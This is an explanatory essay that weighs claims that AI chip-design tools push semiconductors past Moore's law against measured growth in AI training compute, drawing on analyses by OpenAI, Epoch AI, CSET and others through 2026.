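# AI-Assisted Chip Design, Moore's Law and the Growth of AI Training Compute

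## The claim, and what Moore's law and training compute each measure

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. Since about 2012, the training compute of the largest models has grown several times faster than transistor counts. In recent years, chip companies have also begun to use AI in chip-design software. Some in the industry connect these two developments and suggest that AI is taking semiconductors beyond Moore's law.

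One version of the claim that still circulates comes from Synopsys, one of the largest makers of chip-design software. In *AI Chip Design Tools Deliver Autonomous Insights*, a post on the company's blog, Gianfagna (2021) summarised a talk by Stelios Diamantidis, who ran its AI products. Gianfagna cited a finding by the AI laboratory OpenAI that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012, and compared this with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, he wrote, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a 7-fold increase. He later described DSO.ai, a Synopsys product that uses reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to search for better circuit layouts, and looked forward to designers with "infinite insight".

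Gianfagna's post makes one claim about demand, that developers are using many more operations for training, and one about method, that software can now try layouts that engineers have no time to try. Both can be true without either causing the other, and he never writes that DSO.ai produced any of the growth. On a modest reading, demand is growing faster than supply, so chipmakers need every tool they can get, which is a reasonable sales argument. The stronger reading, that AI design tools are a source of the growth, needs evidence that the post does not contain.

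Synopsys has continued to make this pairing, with updated numbers. In *How AI and Semiconductors Will Drive Innovation and Productivity*, Diamantidis (2023) shows a slide headed "Models Outpacing Moore's Law", then discusses the company's AI tools for design, verification and testing. Synopsys' *Cloud native EDA tools & pre-optimized hardware platforms* puts the doubling time of demand at six months instead. Most recently, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI, called GPT-Synopsys, to "dramatically advance and accelerate semiconductor innovation".

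### Doubling times and yearly growth

Sources give some rates as doubling times and others as growth per year. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. For example, a quantity with a doubling time of 6.2 months doubles 12 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 1.94 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.94, or about 3.8. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

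| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 205,000× |
| 4 months | 8× | about 33,000× |
| 6.2 months | 3.8× | about 820× |
| 12 months | 2× | 32× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× |

Diamantidis's slide says training compute grew 694% a year from 2012 to 2021. That means it multiplied by 7.9 each year, or doubled every 4 months, but the chart on the same slide is labelled "3.4-month doubling". Compounded over nine years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of about 29.

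The same arithmetic shows which years Gianfagna's numbers cover. A 300,000-fold rise takes about 18 doublings, which at 3.4 months each is a little over five years. His 7-fold figure for Moore's law also corresponds to between five and six years. Both figures therefore stop around 2017 or 2018, although the post appeared in 2021. In his own timeline, Diamantidis dates the launch of DSO.ai to 2020, so that product did not drive the 300,000-fold growth.

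### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) how the number of components on a chip affects the cost of each one. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each component gets cheaper. Past some point, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, some number of components per chip makes each one cheapest. Moore put that number at 50 for 1965, noted that it had roughly doubled every year, and extended that trend to project 65,000 for 1975.

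Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised the density of components about 32 times. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that engineers had learned to waste less of the surface on insulation and wiring. Mollick (2006) classes this cleverness as part of chip design rather than production.

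Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other two factors, which makes this the most encouraging part of the history of Moore's law for anyone who hopes design tools can speed it up. But Moore thought cleverness was nearly used up. The densest memory chips had almost no idle surface left, and he expected at most another factor of four from it, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Two decades later, Moore's *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) found that chip area and finer lines had stayed close to their old trends, while the contribution of cleverness had disappeared. The two remaining factors depended mainly on manufacturing. Moore had based his limit on memory chips, though, where identical cells sit side by side. Microprocessors were somewhat less dense than memories even then, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* notes, so their designers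 had more unused area to remove.

The physicist and engineer Carver Mead named the law, and its meaning soon broadened. AIwire's *From Moore's Law to SysMoore* (2021) includes a version in which transistors double every 18 months, while DIGITIMES's *Synopsys turns a new page in Moore's Law with software innovation* describes chip performance as doubling every 18 months. Moore joked in 1995 that the term had come to cover almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

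People use "Moore's law" to refer to at least four different quantities. Density is the number of transistors in a given area. Transistors per chip is density multiplied by area, so a manufacturer can raise it just by making bigger chips. Cost per transistor depends on how many transistors fit and on the cost of the factory and its equipment. Chip speed depends on how fast the transistors switch and how designers use them.

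For decades all four improved together. Moore called this an exception to Murphy's law, because shrinking a transistor made it faster and cheaper and reduced its power use, with few trade-offs. He already saw a strain on costs, since a production tool that cost $12,000 in 1968 was about to cost $12 million. At Synopsys' *Digital Design Technology Symposium 2021*, Shankar Krishnamoorthy, who managed digital design at the company, said that performance and power were no longer improving as they had before. Synopsys sells a remedy for this problem, so its diagnosis deserves some caution, but a new manufacturing generation no longer guarantees gains on every measure at once.

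Aart de Geus, then Synopsys's co-chief executive, responded by proposing a new measure, "SysMoore", which adds gains from the whole system to gains from transistors. It may well be a better measure of progress in computing, but getting "past" Moore's law is much easier with it, because Moore never counted the system-wide gains. From here on, Moore's law means transistor density unless the text specifies another version.

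### What training compute counts

Training compute is not a property of a chip at all. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, give the identity that connects them:

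training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

Utilization is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for the results of earlier steps, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range of utilization for language models at 20% to 60%.

*Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, works out the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. The run took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Multiplying these figures by 86,400 seconds per day and an assumed utilization of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

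Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP/s. Erben and colleagues put its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If utilization was 40%, the run took about 67 days, or 1.1 million chip-days. Llama's training compute was some 4,700 times that of ImageGPT. Faster chips account for a factor of 8, using more chips for longer accounts for a factor of about 440, and better utilization accounts for the small remainder. Two models don't establish a trend, and ImageGPT was far from the largest model of its year, but the comparison shows that training compute can grow a thousandfold while chips improve by much less.

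Transistor density enters the identity directly only through peak speed, which depends on how many arithmetic units the chip holds, how many operations each completes per clock cycle, and how fast the clock runs. A denser chip can hold more units, but so can a larger one. Peak speed also depends on the number format. According to Erben and colleagues, a chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train with the shorter format roughly doubles the peak speed available on the same chip. Density can also affect the other factors in the identity indirectly. If a denser process makes each operation cheaper or reduces the power it uses, the same budget pays for more chips or longer runs.

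### How engineers design a chip, and where AI tools act

Chip design starts with an architecture, which sets out what the chip must do and how its arithmetic units, memory and connections fit together. Engineers then describe the circuit in code at the "register-transfer level" (RTL), which specifies how data moves through the chip from one clock tick to the next. In verification, they test whether this code meets the specification. The flow chart in Harvard Edge's *Week 11 Part 1* (2024), a university course page, has an arrow from verification back to the code, because the team returns to the code when it finds a bug. A bug that reaches the factory delays the chip by months and costs millions of dollars.

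Next, synthesis software translates the RTL code into a list of logic gates and their connections. According to *How a chip is designed*, an introductory article, this step also needs a file of constraints, such as the target speed, and a "technology library" that describes the production process. Physical design then turns the list into geometry. In UCD ASEEC's *ASIC Design Flow*, engineers first arrange the large blocks (floorplanning), then position the individual cells (placement), build the network that distributes the clock signal, and route the wires. After final checks on timing and manufacturing rules, the team sends the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out, and manufacture begins.

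Engineers now use AI tools at most of these steps. Placement and floorplanning were early uses because they require searching through an enormous number of options. Gianfagna estimates that one complex chip has 10^90,000 possible floorplans. Generative models help write code and documentation, and Synopsys (2026) has presented an agent that runs the verification cycle by itself. Engineers generally still make the final decisions. According to eInfochips' *Where AI Is Being Applied Across the Chip Design Lifecycle*, a model may scan thousands of layouts, but its output still goes through simulation, formal checks and human review.

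Automation of this work long predates AI. Moore's 1965 article speculated about "design automation procedures" that would turn a logic diagram into a physical circuit. Logic synthesis software later freed engineers from placing gates by hand, and SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* credits it with a multi-million-fold increase in the complexity designers could handle. This is probably the best case for the importance of design tools, because without automation nobody could have used the billions of transistors that factories supplied. But the tools made use of transistor density that came from manufacturing.

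This dependence shows in the technology library, which describes a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as N3 or N2 from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The design software takes the library as given. A tool can pack a layout more tightly within the limits of a node, much as Moore's clever engineers did, but moving to a denser node takes new equipment and new processes at the factory. The division between design and manufacturing is not absolute, since Diamantidis lists manufacturing among the uses of Synopsys's AI suite, but a layout tool such as DSO.ai works on the design side.

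Designing a chip faster does not necessarily make the chip better. In Lincoln Daily News' *Synopsys design software uses AI to make chips more power efficient*, Samsung says that DSO.ai cut one design step from months to weeks. That is a substantial saving, since a major design can take two years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but it doesn't show whether the finished chip was any faster. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described both kinds of gain for the company's Jalapeño chip. According to the summary of his interview in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), AI reduced the area of some components, which makes for a better chip on the same node, and took weeks off the schedule.

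Time saved in design has a limited effect on growth. Suppose chip speed doubles every two years and a new tool brings every future chip forward by three months. At any later date, the best available chip is about 9% faster than it would have been, because 2^(3/24) is about 1.09. This gain comes only once. To raise the growth rate itself, each generation of tools would have to cut the schedule again or improve the chips by more than the previous generation did.

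## How fast training compute grew from 2012 to 2021

The 3.4-month doubling time that Gianfagna cited comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez analyzed 15 AI systems. Other analysts have since repeated the analysis with more systems and later end dates. Their doubling times for the years after 2012 range from about three months to more than two years, although they used similar methods and much of the same data.

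### OpenAI's estimate

Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers published enough detail to work out how much. Their headline growth figure comes from two of these systems. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from September 2012, started the wave of interest in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind presented in October 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The line of best fit through all 15 systems has a doubling time of 3.43 months.

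OpenAI has since changed its comparison with Moore's law. The original wording survives in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which the forecasting group AI Impacts published a day after OpenAI's post. OpenAI originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's law, which would have produced a 12-fold increase. The current version gives 3.4 months for AI and two years for Moore's law, for a 7-fold increase. The change to 3.4 months is only rounding. OpenAI's estimate of AI's growth is still 300,000-fold, which is 25,000 times 12 but about 43,000 times 7, so the slower rate for Moore's law makes the gap look about 70% larger. Two years is the better choice because Moore settled on that rate in 1975.

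In November 2019 four of their colleagues at OpenAI, Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published an addendum that extended the series back to the perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1959. They estimated that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, in line with Moore's law, and that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell away, had hardly affected this rate. These older estimates are rough because the team aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

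The addendum inspired a 2019 headline that still causes confusion, *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster than ever before*. This "seven times" is 24 months divided by 3.4 months, not the 7-fold increase that OpenAI gives for Moore's law. The article also noted that the chart left out the language models BERT and GPT-2, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II. The newest system on the chart was by then almost two years old.

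### Counting operations and timing chips

Developers rarely publish a model's training compute, so analysts have to estimate it. Amodei and Hernandez used two methods and, where they could, checked one against the other.

The first way to estimate training compute is to count the operations the network performs. For each training example, the computer makes a forward pass, which calculates the network's output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network to reduce its error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each layer needs two sets of gradients, one for its adjustable weights and one for its inputs, and calculating each set takes about as many operations as a forward pass. Training on one example therefore takes about three times as many operations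 as a forward pass.

AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps for a forward pass on one image, and each step counts as two operations. Its developers used 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

Amodei and Hernandez used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. They estimated that training AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The rounded inputs above give 0.0056, presumably because Amodei and Hernandez rounded at a different step.

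The second way uses chip time, as in the ImageGPT example in the previous section. AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics chips (GPUs) made for gaming, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. Amodei and Hernandez assumed a utilization of 33%, or one third:

2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two results for AlexNet differ by only 7%. OpenAI gives both for several other systems as well:

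| System | Purpose | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Automated network design | 22 | 31 |

The agreement is reassuring, but estimates based on chip time depend heavily on the assumed utilization. Epoch AI measured rates between 30% and 75% in its own tests on single GPUs, so the standard guess of one third can be off by a factor of two. When a paper doesn't give the number format, analysts also have to guess that, and the chip's peak speed depends on it.

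Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. Errors of this size barely change the doubling time because the total growth is so large. If their figure for AlphaGo Zero is three times too low, the doubling time over the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero is 3.1 months. If it is three times too high, growth was 100,000-fold instead of 300,000-fold and the doubling time is 3.7 months, so measurement error alone cannot raise it from 3.4 months to six.

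Amodei and Hernandez attributed part of the growth in training compute to faster hardware, but thought the main causes were that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. They didn't say how much each factor contributed, but their figures can be used to calculate this for AlexNet and Google's Neural Architecture Search, in which one network designed others. The search ran for 28 days on 800 GPUs, each with a peak of 4.2 trillion FLOP/s, and used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet. Using 800 chips instead of two accounts for a factor of 400, running them for longer for a factor of 5, and faster chips for a factor of 2.7.

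Parallel training took several years to develop. Until 2014 most researchers used between one and eight GPUs, because few had the infrastructure for more. Over the next two years the largest experiments used 10 to 100, and adding chips brought diminishing returns. Researchers then learned to process far more training examples at once and to run many versions of a network side by side. Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) and faster connections between chips further increased the amount of computing an experiment could use.

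### The record after AlphaGo Zero

In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (February 2021), Alex Lyzhov argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. He estimated the compute of recent large experiments and added the estimates to OpenAI's chart. The record for training compute had risen by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings in the three years before. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that returning to the trend line would have required a model trained with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

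Lyzhov's conclusion depended partly on AlphaStar, and the discussion under his post shows how little anyone knew about the largest runs. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for AlphaStar would have kept the trend roughly on track. It rested on the assumption that DeepMind trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov thought that the 14 days covered the whole group, took different figures from DeepMind's later paper, and arrived at 2 × 10^23. Another commenter pointed out that he had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which hold several chips, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, far more than the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for. Lyzhov's main point doesn't need AlphaStar, however, because GPT-3 was also far below the trend line.

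A few months later, Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, reported a doubling time of 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. According to Heim's summary of the series, this estimate is based on 45 systems, three times as many as OpenAI had. For the period OpenAI covered, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, Heim found a doubling time of 3.6 months. The two datasets therefore agree closely on the years they share, and most of the difference comes from the years after 2017.

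Heim found only three systems that had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero: AlphaStar, GPT-3 and Google's chatbot Meena. Lyzhov had placed Meena slightly below AlphaGo Zero, and the corrected figure for AlphaStar is well below it, so perhaps only GPT-3 belongs on the list. Heim was also cautious about the trend because the dataset was incomplete, its inclusion rules were loose, and some important newer systems, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, had needed relatively little compute. When a reader asked why the result differed from OpenAI's, Heim suggested that both different selection rules and a real slowdown contributed.

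### One trend or two

The most thorough of these studies followed in early 2022. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 "milestone" systems published since 1952. To qualify, a system had to have an explicit learning component, experimental results and an advance on earlier work. It also had to be notable, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations or being used in an important product. The team relied on its own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations.

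They divided the history into three trends:

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months |
| 2010–early 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| September 2015–early 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

The first row supports OpenAI's finding that training compute once grew roughly in line with Moore's law. Sevilla and colleagues also found a doubling time of 5.7 months for all systems from 2012 to early 2022, without separating them by scale.

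The large-scale systems are those that used far more compute than others of their time, beginning with an early version of AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues thought that a few large companies had begun to spend so much on flagship projects that these followed a separate trend, which started about 100 times higher but grew more slowly. They thought OpenAI had mixed the two trends. A line from ordinary systems in 2012 to exceptionally expensive ones in 2017 is steeper than either trend over the longer term.

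To test this, they split their data at AlphaZero, the last system in OpenAI's analysis, and calculated doubling times for each part:

| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012–December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) |
| December 2017–February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months (from September 2015) |

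In the column for all systems, growth seems slower over the whole period than in either half. The doubling time is 3.7 months before the December 2017 split and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months for the two periods together. This is because the first period's trend line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the second's begins at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. For large-scale systems, the drop is from 3 × 10^23 to 10^22. The expensive projects of 2017 pulled up the end of the first line, and the systems that came next were mostly much smaller. A single line fitted through all the years includes this drop, which separate lines for the two periods leave out.

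Sevilla and colleagues thought the data could show either a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017 or large-scale systems splitting off from the rest in late 2015. They preferred the second interpretation because regular-scale systems had grown at a similar rate before and after 2017, and because the budgets of the largest projects looked like a clear break with the past. By the rough estimates they cited, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million to train, AlphaStar $12 million and GPT-3 $4.6 million. If these figures are roughly right, no developer in the next few years matched what DeepMind spent on AlphaGo Zero.

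The evidence for the second reading is weak, though. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar doubling times, between about 10 and 12 months, but there were only 16 large-scale systems, and the team said it was not confident in the distinction. In later work for Epoch AI, the researchers dropped the distinction and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at release.

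Two systems cause much of the trouble: AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, both from 2017. An analysis that ends in 2017 has them at its right-hand edge, where they make growth look faster. One that ends in 2021 has them in the middle, where they make growth before 2017 look faster and growth afterwards look slower. Sevilla and colleagues tried leaving them out of a separate analysis of record-setting systems from 2016 to 2022. The doubling time fell from 8.5 to 7.5 months, and the line fitted much better, accounting for 93% of the variation instead of 66%. (In the text of the paper, they put the doubling time with the two systems at about a year, which does not match the 8.5 months in their table.)

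One could also argue for leaving out the Go models on principle. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* notes that most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which is unusual among modern AI systems. But developers did run and pay for that compute, so it should count in an estimate of how much they were able and willing to use in 2017, even though it is a poor guide for forecasting language models.

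The best single figure for the doubling time of training compute from 2012 to 2021 is about six months. The 3.4-month doubling time describes a real burst of growth up to 2017, since all three datasets contain it, but the largest runs were no longer growing that fast by the time most people heard the figure.

### What the difference amounts to

A doubling time of 3.4 months and one of 6.2 months may not sound very different. From September 2012 to June 2021, the 105 months that roughly match Heim's data, they lead to very different totals:

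| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over 105 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI's rate, extended to 2021 | about 2 billion× |
| 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues | about 350,000× |
| 6.2 months | Heim | about 125,000× |
| 24 months | Moore's law | 21× |

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimates that GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet. The extended OpenAI rate implies an increase more than 3,000 times as large as that. The other two rates imply increases that are too small by factors of about 2 and 5, which is unsurprising because they describe notable systems in general, and GPT-3 was the largest of its time. The 694% a year on Diamantidis's slide implies an increase of about 75 million times over the same months, more than 100 times the CSET estimate.

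Even at Heim's rate, training compute grew about 6,000 times more than transistor density would have under Moore's Law. But there is far less growth to explain than the popular 3.4-month doubling time implies, because most of the growth calculated by extending that rate to 2021 never happened.

### Fast growth as a reason for pessimism

OpenAI presented its trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a December 2018 guest post for AI Impacts, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. People had already seen how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought. Faster growth would also be harder to keep up, since it would run into financial and physical limits sooner. He concluded that progress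 would probably slow fairly soon, and that AI would by then have advanced less than people hoped.

Garfinkel pointed out that this is how people usually read such figures in other fields. In drug research, spending has risen exponentially while the rate of discovery has stayed about the same, a pattern the industry calls "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards) and regards as a problem. He asked why AI should be different. One possible answer is that AI needs some threshold amount of compute, perhaps enough to match the human brain, and faster growth means reaching it sooner. Garfinkel accepted the logic but doubted that anyone could establish where the threshold lay, or that reaching it would come close to being enough.

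John Crox replied in 2019, in *On AI and Compute*, that the disagreement depended on how well people could observe the capability of AI. He treated capability as the product of compute and the quality of algorithms. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, either capability is also higher than it seemed or the algorithms are worse than they seemed. Garfinkel's conclusion follows if observers already had a precise idea of capability, but if they had only a vague one, learning that compute was higher could be a reason to raise their estimate of capability.

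Garfinkel was right that the pace could not last, and the record for training compute had already stalled by the time he wrote. His expectation that progress would disappoint has proved much less accurate. Growth in compute slowed but did not stop, and more compute kept producing better models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that larger scale had produced about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. Garfinkel's argument can also support the opposite conclusion, because if compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's rate implied, each unit of it produced more progress.

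### When cost would stop the trend

Lohn and Musser asked how long anyone could afford to keep doubling training compute every 3.4 months. They based their estimates on Google's rental price for TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, which would cost $1.65 million if the chips ran at full speed throughout. They thought $4.6 million was more realistic but used low estimates to avoid exaggerating the problem. By the end of 2021, a training run on the trend line would need just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million.

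From there the projected cost of the largest training run soon overtakes some very expensive projects:

| Date on the trend line | Cost of one training run matches |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) |
| May 2023 | The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | A year of the Apollo program at the same share of today's economy (about $450 billion) |
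| June 2026 | The entire gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States |

These dates assume that the price of compute stays constant. Lohn and Musser also calculate dates for a falling price. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, the cost of a run reaches US GDP five months later, in November 2026. If it doubles every two years, at the pace of Moore's law, the date moves to May 2027. Twenty years of chip improvement at that pace would multiply compute per dollar by about 1,000. At OpenAI's rate, training compute grows by that much in less than three years.

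The supply of chips set a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed every chip in every data center for three years. If they had underestimated the supply by a factor of ten, the limit would have come only a year later. A third difficulty was that the largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so engineers had to split them across hundreds, and the chips then spent more of their time exchanging results.

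Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. They were somewhat inconsistent about whether it had. They wrote in their introduction that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but their own trend line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared, more than five times what GPT-3 used. The size of the gap again depends heavily on the starting point. AlphaGo Zero was far above the fitted line, and a doubling every 3.4 months from there would have led to about a million petaflop/s-days by the time GPT-3 appeared, almost 300 times what it used.

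The trend had broken by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or some 230,000 petaflop/s-days. The CSET trend line had by then reached about 19 million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of nearly $9 billion. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) reports that OpenAI claimed to have spent $100 million.

The brief's separate guess about GPT-4, made more than a year before the model's release, came much closer. Lohn and Musser assumed that GPT-4 would have 100 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3, and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. Both figures are about twice the later estimates. They were this close partly by luck, because developers had meanwhile learned to train smaller models on more data. Lohn later calculated that $100 million would pay for a single model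 of at most 520 billion parameters, compared with the 17.5 trillion assumed in the brief.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow the break. They expected progress to depend much more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and much less on larger training runs. In 2023 Lohn still saw signs of slowing growth in the gaps between GPT models, which had lengthened from about 250 days between the first and second to 500 between the second and third and 1,000 between the third and fourth. But developers have kept increasing the training compute of frontier language models about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, slower than OpenAI's rate but much faster than Moore's law.

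Spending helps to explain why the faster rate did not last. At constant compute prices, doubling every 3.4 months requires budgets to grow 11.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the cost of a final training run grew only about 3-fold a year between 2009 and 2022. Compute could outpace the combined growth in budgets and chip performance per dollar only while researchers had spare capacity. Epoch AI has tentatively suggested that they had it before 2018, because experiments were small compared with the available hardware and could be scaled up quickly on growing GPU clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, researchers needed large, purpose-built clusters.

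## The trend to 2026, split into more chips, longer runs and faster chips

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated its analysis of training compute with 333 estimates for notable models published between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 in its 2022 paper. It concluded that training compute was still growing 4- to 5-fold a year, much as it had found in 2022. The exact rate depends on which models one includes:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
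|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier models (top 10) | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Frontier models, with both | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

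Training compute grew by far the fastest for language models, probably because developers had at first trained them with much less compute than the largest systems in other fields. Language models caught up around mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and growth in compute for the largest ones then slowed to about 5-fold a year.

Growth in the training compute of frontier models also slowed around 2018, and the estimate of the later rate again depends on whether the two Go programs are included. The rate is 4.2-fold without them and 3.3-fold with them, assuming that the lines before and after the slowdown meet. If the trend can also jump at that point, the rates are 4.8-fold without them and 4.4-fold with them. Epoch AI preferred 4.2-fold but said it was not confident in this reading.

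Epoch AI has since revised its own estimate for AlphaGo Zero. In a table that runs to September 2025, it lists the program at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/200 of OpenAI's estimate. This may be because it no longer counts the simulated games. On the new figure, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, not 300,000 times, which means compute doubled about every six months between the two.

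Epoch AI checked its estimate of 4- to 5-fold annual growth by extrapolating from GPT-3 to the training compute of later models. At 4-fold a year, the largest model in March 2023 would have used 10^25 FLOP, and at 5-fold, 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, used about 2 × 10^25. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the data behind the 4- to 5-fold rate already included GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found annual growth rates from 3.2-fold (all notable models) to 6.9-fold (frontier models). Extrapolating at those rates gives between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which includes the actual figure but is too wide a range to be very informative.

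Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of the five largest language models at any time has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4- to 6-fold a year.

### The largest known training run

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI estimates that it took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, some 45 times as much as GPT-4. But about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, and many of those are among the newest leading models. The seven models with the largest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and none from Anthropic, whose Claude models are among the strongest available.

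Few leading developers now publish enough detail for an analyst to count operations or chip time. When they don't, Epoch AI estimates training compute from leaks, data center size, reported costs or benchmark scores. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra counts as "likely", its true training compute could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

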